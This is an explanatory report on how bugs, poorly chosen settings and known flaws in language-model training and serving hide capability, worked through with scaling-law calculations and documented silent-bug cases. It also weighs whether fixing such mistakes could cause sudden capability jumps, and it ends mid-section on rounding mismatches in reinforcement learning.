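# Unfixed engineering mistakes in AI training: how much capability they hide and whether fixing them could cause sudden jumps

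## How frontier models are trained and what an overhang is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Nearly all frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Their developers write a lot of code and choose many settings, and they make some mistakes in both. An engineering mistake is a bug, a badly chosen setting or a known design flaw that makes a trained model weaker than it could have been with the same resources. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published records of how their models had improved, which made it easier to study how much capability such mistakes hide and whether fixing them could make models much stronger in a short time.

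### The three stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

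In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, groups reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) as post-training. In his account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions, lets it apply what it knows.

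Serving is the last stage: the developer runs the finished model on computers that answer users' requests.

Mistakes can occur at all three stages, and the stage largely determines how much retraining a repair requires. An error in pretraining affects the parameters that all later training builds on, so removing its whole effect usually takes another pretraining run. After an error in reinforcement learning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stage. A serving error leaves the parameters unchanged but gives users worse answers than the model could produce. Correcting the software improves the answers immediately, without any training.

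### Loss and hyperparameters

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A probability of 0.2 for the right token contributes 1.61 to that average, and a probability of 1 contributes nothing, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as *e* raised to the power of the loss.

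The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", and that its scores shift with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A small statistical study by Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, supports the first objection. It took 19 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared their scores on a broad capability index with the loss of their underlying pretrained models. At equal loss, index scores still rose over time, about half as fast as at the open frontier (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). It is unknown whether closed models behave the same way, but loss records will show mistakes in pretraining much better than mistakes in the later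 stages.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses before training, whereas the model learns its parameters from data. Model size and the amount of training text are hyperparameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list others: the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and its schedule over the run, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments), the optimiser (which computes the adjustments), and the ratio of the network's width to its depth. They explain that errors in these settings are hard to avoid because a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once, and so has to choose the hyperparameters beforehand using smaller runs. Even their study varied only model size and training length, and relied on earlier work and rules of thumb for the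 rest.

### From loss to computation

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the best-known one from more than 400 training runs, on models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The version below comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at the institute Epoch AI who refitted the constants to 240 of those runs because the published ones fitted the data badly:

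L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text itself is unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, the next word could be "chocolate" or "cheese". The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by finite training, and it shrinks as D grows. The second and third terms together make up the reducible loss, the part that better or bigger training can remove.

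For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.082 and a data penalty of 0.075. Together these make a reducible loss of 0.157, out of a total loss of 1.974. More than nine tenths of the total is the floor, which a model of this kind cannot reduce. It can improve only by reducing the rest, so tiny differences in loss can matter a great deal.

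How much computation is a given difference worth? Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, six for each parameter and token, so at a fixed budget a larger model must make do with less text. Suppose the developer raises N by 1% and lowers D by 1%. The size penalty falls by about 0.3478% of itself and the data penalty rises by about 0.3658% of itself. At the best mix the two changes cancel:

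0.3478 × size penalty = 0.3658 × data penalty

This has to hold at every budget. The penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion, and they must shrink at the same rate as C grows. Let the best N grow as C^a, which leaves D to grow as C^(1−a). The size penalty then falls as C^(−0.3478a) and the data penalty as C^(−0.3658(1−a)). Setting the exponents equal gives a = 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.513, and the common exponent is 0.3478 × 0.513, or about 0.178. Along the best mix, then:

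reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.178)

Since *a* is close to one half, model size and the amount of training data should grow at roughly the same rate, and the constants imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

The rule also works in reverse. If a correction cuts reducible loss by 10%, the developer would otherwise have needed (1/0.9)^(1/0.178) times the computation for the same result, which is about 1.8 times. The conversion is steep, as further cases show, with the fall in total loss worked out for a model like Chinchilla:

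| Cut in reducible loss | Fall in total loss | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 1.06 times |
| 5% | 0.008 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 0.016 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 0.031 | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 0.078 | 49 times |

A bug that raises the total loss by less than 1% can thus waste almost half of a training budget, and it would be easy to overlook.

These figures convert loss into computation only roughly. The exponents are the more certain part. Besiroglu and colleagues give each a standard error of 0.02, and moving both by that much keeps the factor of 1.8 between 1.7 and 1.9. Uncertainty about the floor matters more. The estimate of 1.8172 has a standard error of 0.03, which is a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. With the exponent unchanged, a fall of 0.016 in total loss would be worth 1.6 times the computation if the floor were 0.03 lower, and 2.1 times if it were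 0.03 higher. An outsider who sees only a model's total loss has to guess the floor before converting a change in loss into computation.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such fits. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the choice of count did not meaningfully change the fitted constants or the ratio of 20 to 1. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that, on one collection of training runs, roughly halves the error of the Chinchilla form within the range of the data, though its advantage is less consistent far outside that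 range. Frontier models lie far outside it, and their developers train them on different data with different designs, so the exponent of 0.178 is only a reasonable default for them.

Not every departure from the best mix of model size and data is a mistake. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of serving the model. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, a developer with many users usually does better to train a smaller model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained for this reason. Their developers accepted a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training budget.

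### Compute-equivalent gain

Two training methods are usually compared by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training computation the old method would need to match the new one. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a model trained the old way takes three times the computation to reach the same pretraining loss, so the new method has a gain of 3. For performance on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes the cruder procedure of finding a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger one without it, and treating the ratio of their training computation as a lower bound on the gain.

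Correcting a mistake has a compute-equivalent gain, like any other improvement, but the gain may depend on scale. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. An improvement that depends on scale has no single gain, so a mistake may do little harm in a small test run and a lot at full size, or the other way round. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the paper behind those experiments, adds that the choice of reference model can make progress look unbounded or non-existent.

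Gains from separate changes also do not simply multiply. Forethought reports from the same paper that a group of smaller changes to the transformer yielded a combined gain of 1.3x, although their separate effects implied 3.5x. Estimating the total effect of many mistakes by multiplying their individual effects therefore risks a large overestimate.

### Four kinds of overhang

In debates about AI forecasting, an overhang is a reserve of capability that could be released quickly once one missing piece arrives. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* notes that researchers define the term in several different ways and advises them to define it whenever they use it. At least four things are called overhangs or could be.

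**Unused hardware** is the oldest sense of "overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when the software for them arrives. Some people have argued that AI developers should therefore keep using a sizable share of the world's computing power, so that unused hardware doesn't build up and change stays gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects this argument, partly because intelligence probably has threshold effects.

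**Unused discoveries** are better methods that developers have not yet used at full scale. Sometimes developers can't use them because they lack the training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computation to exploit them. Beyond that point, further improvements to the algorithms have no effect until computation increases.

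**Capability that users have not drawn out** is better performance that a finished model's parameters already support. A better prompt, better tools or more time to reason would bring it out, a process specialists call elicitation.

**Capability lost to mistakes** is the extra capability developers could get from existing computing power and data by correcting their bugs, bad settings and known flaws. This is the hidden overhang, the only one of the four that the rest of this report discusses. It can overlap with the others. For instance, a fault in serving software also leaves a finished model performing below its ability, but users can't fix it with a better prompt. The hidden overhang differs from the others most clearly in who can know about it. Outsiders can estimate stocks of chips, and anyone with access to a model can try to get more out of it. But even the developer may not know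 about a silent bug, which is an error that lowers quality without stopping the run or raising an alarm.

The question is how large this hidden overhang is in frontier models, and whether its release could cause a jump, meaning a gain that arrives faster than the trend. A jump is measured in months of progress at the earlier rate, so its size depends on the trend as well as the correction. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a correction worth 1.8 times the computation brings forward about three months of progress. At the twofold rate it brings forward about ten months, and at the fiftyfold rate less than two. The open questions are whether uncorrected mistakes of that size or larger exist, whether developers would correct many of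 them together or one by one, and how much warning anyone outside the company would have before the stronger model existed.

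## What counts as an unfixed mistake, and the argument for a sudden jump

The apparent size of the hidden overhang depends on what counts as a mistake. With hindsight, anyone can describe an improvement in training as fixing a defect in the old method. By that loose definition, every past model was full of mistakes, and today's models trivially are too. A useful definition has to exclude discoveries nobody had made when the model was trained.

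### Bugs, bad settings and known flaws

A bug is a difference between what the code does and what its programmers meant it to do. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, describes one from a 2022 reinforcement learning course at Berkeley. Students had to train a simulated creature to run, and they passed if its score, the distance it covered, averaged more than 300. The starter code should have replayed past experience in random order, but it always replayed it in the order it happened. Liu's creature still learned, though its scores swung between about 250 and 300. Liu passed by trying many random starting points and submitting the best results. After the deadline, the professor announced a one-line correction that would have let the score climb smoothly to 350.

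A bad setting is a poorly chosen hyperparameter value in code that otherwise works as intended. Liu quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's list of common errors, which includes both bugs and bad settings. In one example, a programmer mirrors images to get more training examples but forgets to mirror the labels. In another, the programmer limits the size of the loss instead of the size of the adjustments, so training ignores unusual examples. Other errors include choosing the wrong learning rate or model size. Karpathy warns that programmers get an error message only if they are lucky: "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse."

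A known flaw is a weakness in the design itself that practitioners recognise but leave in place because changing it is costly or risky. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had several. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) called it a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018" and thought OpenAI had kept the old design mostly because the software around it was already debugged. If so, OpenAI accepted a known flaw partly to avoid introducing new bugs.

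An invention is a method that nobody had, or that nobody knew would work. Three questions help to tell a correction from an invention. Does the change restore what the designers intended? Could they have known about the problem at the time, with the methods and computing power they had? Is the change easy to make once somebody knows about the problem? For most bugs, the answer to all three is yes, but other cases are harder to classify.

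### Four cases

**A missing normalisation factor.** Around 2019, Branwen, Shawn Presser and others trained image generators with compare_gan, a Google code library that included a design called BigGAN. Networks like this one repeatedly normalise their internal signals to a standard range, then multiply them by a learned factor called gamma, which should be close to 1. The library's code failed to add 1 to gamma, so gamma was close to 0 and the network had to learn from signals that it had almost erased. It still produced images, but they were worse than the original BigGAN's. According to Liu, the group found the cause only after it had disbanded.

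This meets all three criteria for a bug. The designers had intended gamma to be near 1, anyone could have compared the code with the original design, and the repair took one line. But somebody still had to train a model to benefit from the repair, and one corrected run had been going for two months when its developers described the fix.

Many inventions are as short as bug fixes, so you can't tell from an edit's length whether it fixed a mistake. Branwen has pointed out that very deep networks started to work when researchers added one to three lines of code that let signals skip over layers. Nobody had thought of those lines before, so earlier programmers hadn't left them out by mistake.

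**A wrong scaling rule.** In 2020 and 2021, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with Chinchilla in 2022. Developers had got the models they specified, so in a narrow sense there was nothing to restore, but they hadn't got the lowest loss for their money, which was what they wanted. They could probably have known the rule was wrong, since fairly small experiments give the corrected rule if the learning rate and batch size suit each model size. The correction also added nothing to the cost of the next run. The rule therefore counts as a bad setting, although much of the field shared it.

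The correction, which practitioners were using to avoid the old error, contained a smaller one. Its published constants disagreed with the study's other results until Besiroglu and colleagues refitted them.

**GPT-3's tokenizer** split numbers in a way that made arithmetic hard. Branwen noticed in 2020 that writing numbers with commas markedly improved the model's addition of five-digit numbers. The tokenizer worked as specified, but its designers surely hadn't wanted it to make the model bad at addition. It counts as a known flaw because users could easily add the commas, but OpenAI could replace the tokenizer only by pretraining a new model.

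Since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In retrospect, having to answer without thinking seems like an obvious defect of the older models. Part of the solution was known early. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported "really striking gains" from prompting models to reason step by step and from training them on their own outputs, and complained that people were still using models in "extremely dumb ways".

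Even so, reasoning models are better described as an invention than as a fixed mistake. GPT-3 predicted text, as OpenAI had designed it to. Developers still had to find a training method that worked at scale, and the gains required long reinforcement learning runs and more computation for every answer. There was an overhang between 2022 and 2024, but it consisted mostly of unused discoveries and abilities that users had not drawn out.

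### Where correcting turns into inventing

Some changes fit both descriptions. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method from 2021, calculates two adjustments at every step and applies only the second. One programmer thought this threw away useful information, so they blended the two adjustments and got better results. Other researchers soon published much the same change as a new technique.

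Recognising a flaw can also be much easier than repairing it. GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Branwen listed this among its weaknesses. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains why developers couldn't just raise the limit. The original transformer could process long texts in principle, but its memory demands would have left the chips almost idle. In 2019 a redesign of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat. Later redesigns recovered most of the lost quality. The flaw was obvious to everybody, but repairing it took several inventions, so a recognised weakness should count as a mistake only once a usable fix exists.

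Apparent inventions can also turn out to be better tuning. In the 2010s, researchers proposed many variants of GANs, a family of image generators, but nearly all the leading variants could reach similar scores given a large enough computing budget.

All this can change an estimate of the overhang severalfold. For example, OpenAI repeatedly changed the design of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, while training it, and the game changed too. OpenAI then trained a new version, called Rerun, from scratch with the finished code. According to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Rerun won 98% of its games against the final version of the original with only 20% as much training.

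Judged in hindsight, the first run wasted at least four fifths of its training, which suggests a hidden overhang of fivefold or more. But OpenAI explained that it couldn't have started with Rerun, because the finished code contained what it had learned from the first run. If a mistake has to be something the developer could have known about at the time, only part of the fivefold gain came from correcting mistakes, and we can't tell from the 20% figure how large that part was. Whether the overhang looks alarming or negligible could therefore depend on the definition alone. For a language model, a fivefold gain would equal more than eight months of progress at Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate.

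The strict definition is more useful for forecasting because it covers only the capability a developer could gain without first discovering something new. This is the part that could plausibly arrive quickly.

### The five premises

A large overhang is not enough to produce a sudden jump. The full argument has five premises:

1. Frontier training contains mistakes that nobody has noticed or removed.
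2. Together, these mistakes cost a lot of capability.
3. Developers can correct them quickly and cheaply.
4. The gains arrive together.
5. They arrive before anyone outside the developer can react.

If all five are true, a developer could make its models much stronger without buying more computing power, and outsiders would find out too late to do anything about it.

Each premise after the first can be false even if the ones above it are true. There may be hundreds of mistakes that barely matter, because networks learn to compensate for many of them. The mistakes may matter a great deal but be too expensive to fix, as known flaws often are. They may be cheap to fix, but developers may find them one at a time. Even a real jump may come with warning, for instance if the developer spends months training the corrected model and publishes early results.

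Outsiders can also react too slowly even when there is no jump, because a company that improves its models steadily and keeps quiet about it can still surprise them.

Fixing mistakes is more likely to cause a noticeable jump if the gains arrive together. Suppose a developer finds ten mistakes, each of which raises reducible loss by about 1%. Correcting one has the same effect as using about 1.06 times the computation, which is nine days of progress at the tenfold annual rate. That rate already brings an improvement of about 1.21 times every month, so nobody would notice one such correction a month. Making all ten corrections in a single new pretraining run would add about three months of progress at once, or less if the gains overlapped.

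The argument can also be unlikely to hold even if each of its five premises is plausible. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

A less obvious weakness is that the evidence for each premise tends to come from a different kind of mistake. Known flaws are the best evidence that frontier models contain mistakes, but developers leave them in place because they are hard to fix. Silent bugs are often easy to fix, but nobody can measure how much an undiscovered bug reduces capability. The argument works only if the same mistakes are present, substantially reduce capability and are easy to fix. Bad settings may come closest to meeting all three conditions. Much of the field followed the wrong scaling rule for about two years, and following the right one took no extra compute.

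### Branwen's version

Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, asks why artificial networks need so much more data than people do. One possible answer is that biological neurons are a nearly perfect design, while artificial ones are "severely hobbled by mistakes that will seem as tragically obvious in hindsight" as some earlier mistakes do now. His examples are doing without backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter contributed to an error, and using sigmoid functions, an older way to turn an artificial neuron's inputs into its output. By the stricter definition, the lack of backpropagation was at first a missing invention rather than a mistake.

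Branwen presents this answer to argue against it. He considers it "highly plausible until recently", but points out that none of the proposed brain-like learning rules works better than backpropagation. The transformer was still a relevant baseline seven years after its publication, and quite different network designs improve with scale at similar rates. He also asks why scaling laws are so smooth if today's networks are fundamentally inferior, since one might then expect the laws to break or level off far below human ability.

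These are good objections to the idea that the whole design is wrong. They have much less force against ordinary bugs and bad settings, because a mistake can do a lot of damage and leave the scaling law perfectly smooth. Suppose a bug wastes the same share of computation at every scale, so that a developer who pays for C operations gets the benefit of only C/1.8. The scaling law from the previous section then becomes:

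reducible loss is proportional to (C/1.8)^(−0.178) = 1.11 × C^(−0.178)

The loss is 11% higher at every budget, but the exponent is the same and the curve is just as smooth. A developer whose runs all contain the bug would see nothing odd in the curve. A mistake would change the curve's slope only if the percentage it added to the loss grew or shrank with scale.

Branwen proposes that developers use the wrong settings. He suggests that current models memorise their data too easily and so never find the deeper patterns. He would train a far larger network, with more than 10 trillion and possibly more than 100 trillion parameters, on only about 100 million words, while repeatedly raising the learning rate very high and lowering it again. He expects this model to perform poorly until near the end of its training. That would explain why nobody has found the method, since developers tend to abandon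 runs that look bad early. It would also mean that developers could not foresee the later improvement from early results.

This is closer to an untested invention than to a mistake in the strict sense. Most of the ingredients are well known, but nobody knows whether the combination works, and finding out would take a very large training run. Branwen doesn't expect it to succeed, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* carries the confidence label "unlikely".

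His other writing supports both sides. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* credits recent progress "almost entirely" to hardware and better use of it, and calls automated searches for better network designs a waste of computation compared with enlarging a standard model. This suggests that design errors don't hold back much capability. But he has also argued, in an online discussion about AI systems that write code, that a system can be 99.9% of the way to human ability and still be useless, so there may be no warning before the one-line fix that completes it. This is about the strongest version of the fifth premise. It depends on systems becoming useful very suddenly, which is hard to reconcile with how much people already use imperfect models.

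### Thresholds

Some forum writers think that even small corrections could have very large effects near a threshold. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model starts to improve its own ways of thinking while it is still in training, so a slight early advantage keeps growing. One writer compares this to two schoolchildren who score 98% and 100% on a test. The second is a little more curious and productive, reads more and better books, and is far ahead by the end of university. In the same way, slightly better hyperparameters might produce a vastly more capable model.

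If that were true, the argument for a jump wouldn't need a large overhang. But the evidence for it is an analogy with people, and its proponents claim only that it is plausible. Corrections also wouldn't have a special role in crossing a threshold, because a model 6% short of it in effective computation could cross it with 6% more computing power, which developers add all the time.

### The sceptics

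Many sceptics accept that models contain mistakes but doubt that correcting them would do much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on five refinements, including better tokenizers and a better learning-rate schedule. Together, the five helped less than using 1.5 times as much computation would have. The post adds perhaps another factor of two for tricks the experiments left out. One critic replied that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, and that the Muon optimiser alone is worth about a factor of two.

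If refinements that researchers deliberately looked for are usually worth so little, it would be surprising if fixing an unnoticed bug were worth much more. But this argument is suggestive at best, because there is no limit to how much harm a bug can do, and the worst unnoticed bugs may hurt a model more than any single refinement helps it.

The same critic raised a case that is harder to explain. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, match two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. No published method obviously accounts for the difference. Gopher may have had better data, since its training data contained far more books, or DeepMind may have chosen better settings. The two sides didn't settle the question, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell mistakes from other causes even when they can see the results.

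In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis doubts that the result would kill everyone even if AI systems rapidly took current methods as far as they can go, because these methods need too much data and generalise too poorly. Ruthenis treats this weakness as a limit of the technology, whereas Branwen, who is puzzled by it, thinks different settings might remove it.

Other sceptics hold that corrections are already part of the trend. Developers have presumably been fixing bugs and improving settings for as long as anyone has measured progress. If they continue at the same rate, the corrections add nothing to a forecast based on the trend, however many mistakes remain, and a sudden jump would require a burst of corrections. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah likewise argue that change will be mostly gradual.

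Suppose, for illustration, that fixing mistakes has supplied a fifth of the tenfold annual improvement on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.6 times a year. If the remaining mistakes were worth 1.8 times the computation, fixing them at that rate would take about fifteen months and keep progress on trend. A developer that fixed them all in one new model would gain up to three months of progress. It would then have nothing left to fix, so its progress would be about a fifth slower for the next fifteen months, unless its new code introduced more mistakes.

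## How bugs go unnoticed in training and serving

The argument for a sudden jump starts from the premise that frontier training contains mistakes nobody has noticed or removed. Most of the public evidence about bugs comes from open-source software that many developers share, though OpenAI and Anthropic have also described a few faults in their own systems. Bugs are common everywhere people have looked, but few people have measured how much they reduce capability.

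### Why a faulty network still learns

If one part of a network is faulty, training still improves the other parts, and after enough steps they partly make up for the fault. The loss falls much as it would in a run without the bug.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from Amazon involving gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that divides some of its work among 32 sub-networks called experts. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of a table of parameters in every expert. The tables were square, so the swap left their shape unchanged and no check caught it. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, which means the model typically gave the right token a chance of one in 26 million instead of 23%. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed Amazon's tests for stable training.

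Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have spotted this fault. Amazon could work out that loss because OpenAI had already released the finished model. A developer pretraining a new model has no such reference, since nobody has trained that design on that data before. The underlying software libraries have a similar problem. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no general test can catch every silent bug, because the correct output depends on the function, its input and how a program calls it.

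Even with a correct run for comparison, a bug can take hours to show. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that appeared when several chips shared the table that converts tokens into numbers. The code selected wrong entries from the table, but later layers absorbed much of the error. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% away from that of a correct run. The researchers could find the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the intermediate results of a single step with those of a trusted single-chip version. Their method detected 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training framework, including three new ones.

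Jiang and colleagues add that developers typically use a few percentage points as the threshold for suspecting a bug. By the scaling law given earlier, that is very loose. For a model like Chinchilla, 3% of the total loss is 0.059, more than a third of the reducible loss. A developer whose finished model had a loss 3% too high would need about six times the computation to reach the correct loss without fixing the bug. (The 3% gap in the experiment opened early in a short run, so that particular bug was not necessarily so expensive.)

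Silent bugs produce wrong results without a crash. They made up 24.3% of the 1,000 fixed bugs that Chen and colleagues studied in four deep-learning frameworks, a study cited by Wen and colleagues. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues searched three training frameworks and five recently released open models and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least half of the silent ones occurred in runs that passed the stability tests. When computing the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, one framework ignored the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop. Another error gave one group of parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash an adjustment signal eight times too strong.

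Amazon was looking where bugs are especially likely. The models were new, and 28 of the 61 problems appeared in parts that a standard model of this type lacks. A frontier developer designs such parts itself and presumably tests them more thoroughly than an outside team can, but it also keeps adding new ones and has no finished model from another developer to check them against. AI agents have found errors even in a small training codebase, so simple code can have bugs too.

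### Comparing a run with its scaling law

Developers can estimate what a correct run would reach by fitting a scaling law to small runs and extending it to the large one. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Metz illustrates this with a simple image classifier. Metz chose a learning rate on three narrow networks, then trained eight networks of different widths. Their losses lay close to a straight line over more than a hundredfold range of widths. But the loss of a network a little over ten times wider was far worse than predicted.

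To find out why, Metz ran 432 trials, with 12 widths, 12 learning rates and three random starting points for each combination. Wider networks needed lower learning rates. With a lower rate, the large network came close to the original prediction, so the gap had come from a learning rate that was too high. Metz suggests that developers treat any such gap as evidence that something is wrong with the set-up, and has heard that OpenAI often works this way.

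A departure from the line does not show what caused it, though. Metz could run 432 trials only because the networks were tiny, and warns that some other setting may cause trouble at the next tenfold increase in size.

The check also has a blind spot. It detects an error only if the error does more damage in the large run than the trend from the small runs implies. As the previous section showed, a bug that wastes a constant share of computation leaves the curve perfectly smooth. Even a bug that gets worse with scale can escape if it does so steadily. Measure computation C in multiples of the smallest run, and suppose that a developer who pays for C gets the benefit of only C^0.9. The scaling law becomes:

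reducible loss is proportional to (C^0.9)^(−0.178) = C^(−0.160)

On logarithmic axes this is still a straight line, but a flatter one. A run a million times larger than the smallest would waste three quarters of its computation but perform exactly as the developer expected. The developer would measure an exponent of 0.160 and probably attribute it to the network or the data. The 2020 rule for choosing model size was an error of this kind, and it affected every run used to fit the curve.

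### Dividing by the wrong number

Two well-documented bugs arose because programmers averaged over texts of different lengths as though all the lengths were equal.

One affected gradient accumulation, a way of training on batches that are too large for a chip's memory. The program splits the batch into micro-batches, adds up the adjustments they call for, and applies the total. The result should be the same as for the undivided batch. But the code computed the mean loss per token within each micro-batch and then took the mean of those means. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 1,000 tokens with a mean loss of 2:

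- with the bug: (4 + 2)/2 = 3
- done correctly: (10 × 4 + 1,000 × 2)/1,010 = 2.02

The bug gives the 10 tokens half of the total weight, so each of them counts about 50 times as much as it should, and each of the other 1,000 counts about half as much.

The bug made training loss rise when a programmer split the same batch into more pieces. *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) traces its first discovery to 2021, but commonly used software still had the bug when Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. A popular explanation was rounding error, although adding up the numbers more precisely had made no difference. Daniel and Michael, who develop the training software Unsloth, removed the division from the loss calculation, and the loss curves then matched however the batch was split. They released a correction within about a week of the rediscovery and helped Hugging Face,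 whose training library is very widely used, do the same.

They measured the damage by comparing model parameters. In a small fine-tuning run, the distance between the faulty model's parameters and those from full-batch training grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the batch was split into more pieces, and the correction cut this error more than tenfold. They gave no evidence that the faulty models were worse at any task.

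They also wrote that the bug harmed everyone's training, including pretraining, but this is probably too strong. In pretraining, developers usually pack text into sequences of a fixed length, so the micro-batches contain equal numbers of tokens and the two ways of averaging give the same result. The bug can also lower the loss. If the two losses in the example are swapped, the buggy calculation gives 3 instead of the correct 3.98. Their claimed proof that the bug always raises the loss assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length.

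Similar errors are easy to reintroduce. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library's training program still divides by the number of micro-batches if a programmer writes a custom loss function and omits one argument. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* repairs a related fault in DeepSpeed, another training library that scaled down only part of the adjustment in some set-ups.

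In reinforcement learning, uneven lengths led models to write longer and longer wrong answers. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO, a method in which the model answers each question several times. Training then strengthens the answers that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. GRPO's formula divides each answer's influence by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens. Among right answers, the formula favours short ones.

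Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), the year after GRPO appeared. Researchers had already seen the symptom, which was that answers kept getting longer during training, but many took it as a sign that the models were learning to reason.

In GRPO, dividing by sequence length is a design flaw, because it is part of the formula. The formula for PPO, an older method, has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. In that code it was a bug, and it predated GRPO. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

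Their correction made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same, so the bias had mainly wasted computation. Two later studies support this conclusion. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a set of experiments with the corrected formula and found the same trends. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of averaging the loss in much larger experiments and concluded that such choices mostly change how efficiently a run uses computation and have little effect on how good the model eventually becomes.

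One framework's implementation of the correction had a bug of its own, which Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had to fix before running their experiments for *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*.

### Rounding errors

Those experiments dealt with a more harmful fault. Reinforcement learning normally uses two programs: a sampling engine that generates answers quickly and a training engine that computes the parameter updates. Both hold the same parameters, so they should give every token the same probability. In practice they round numbers differently, so their probabilities differ. The training engine's updates are then slightly wrong, because it computes them as if it had generated the answers itself.

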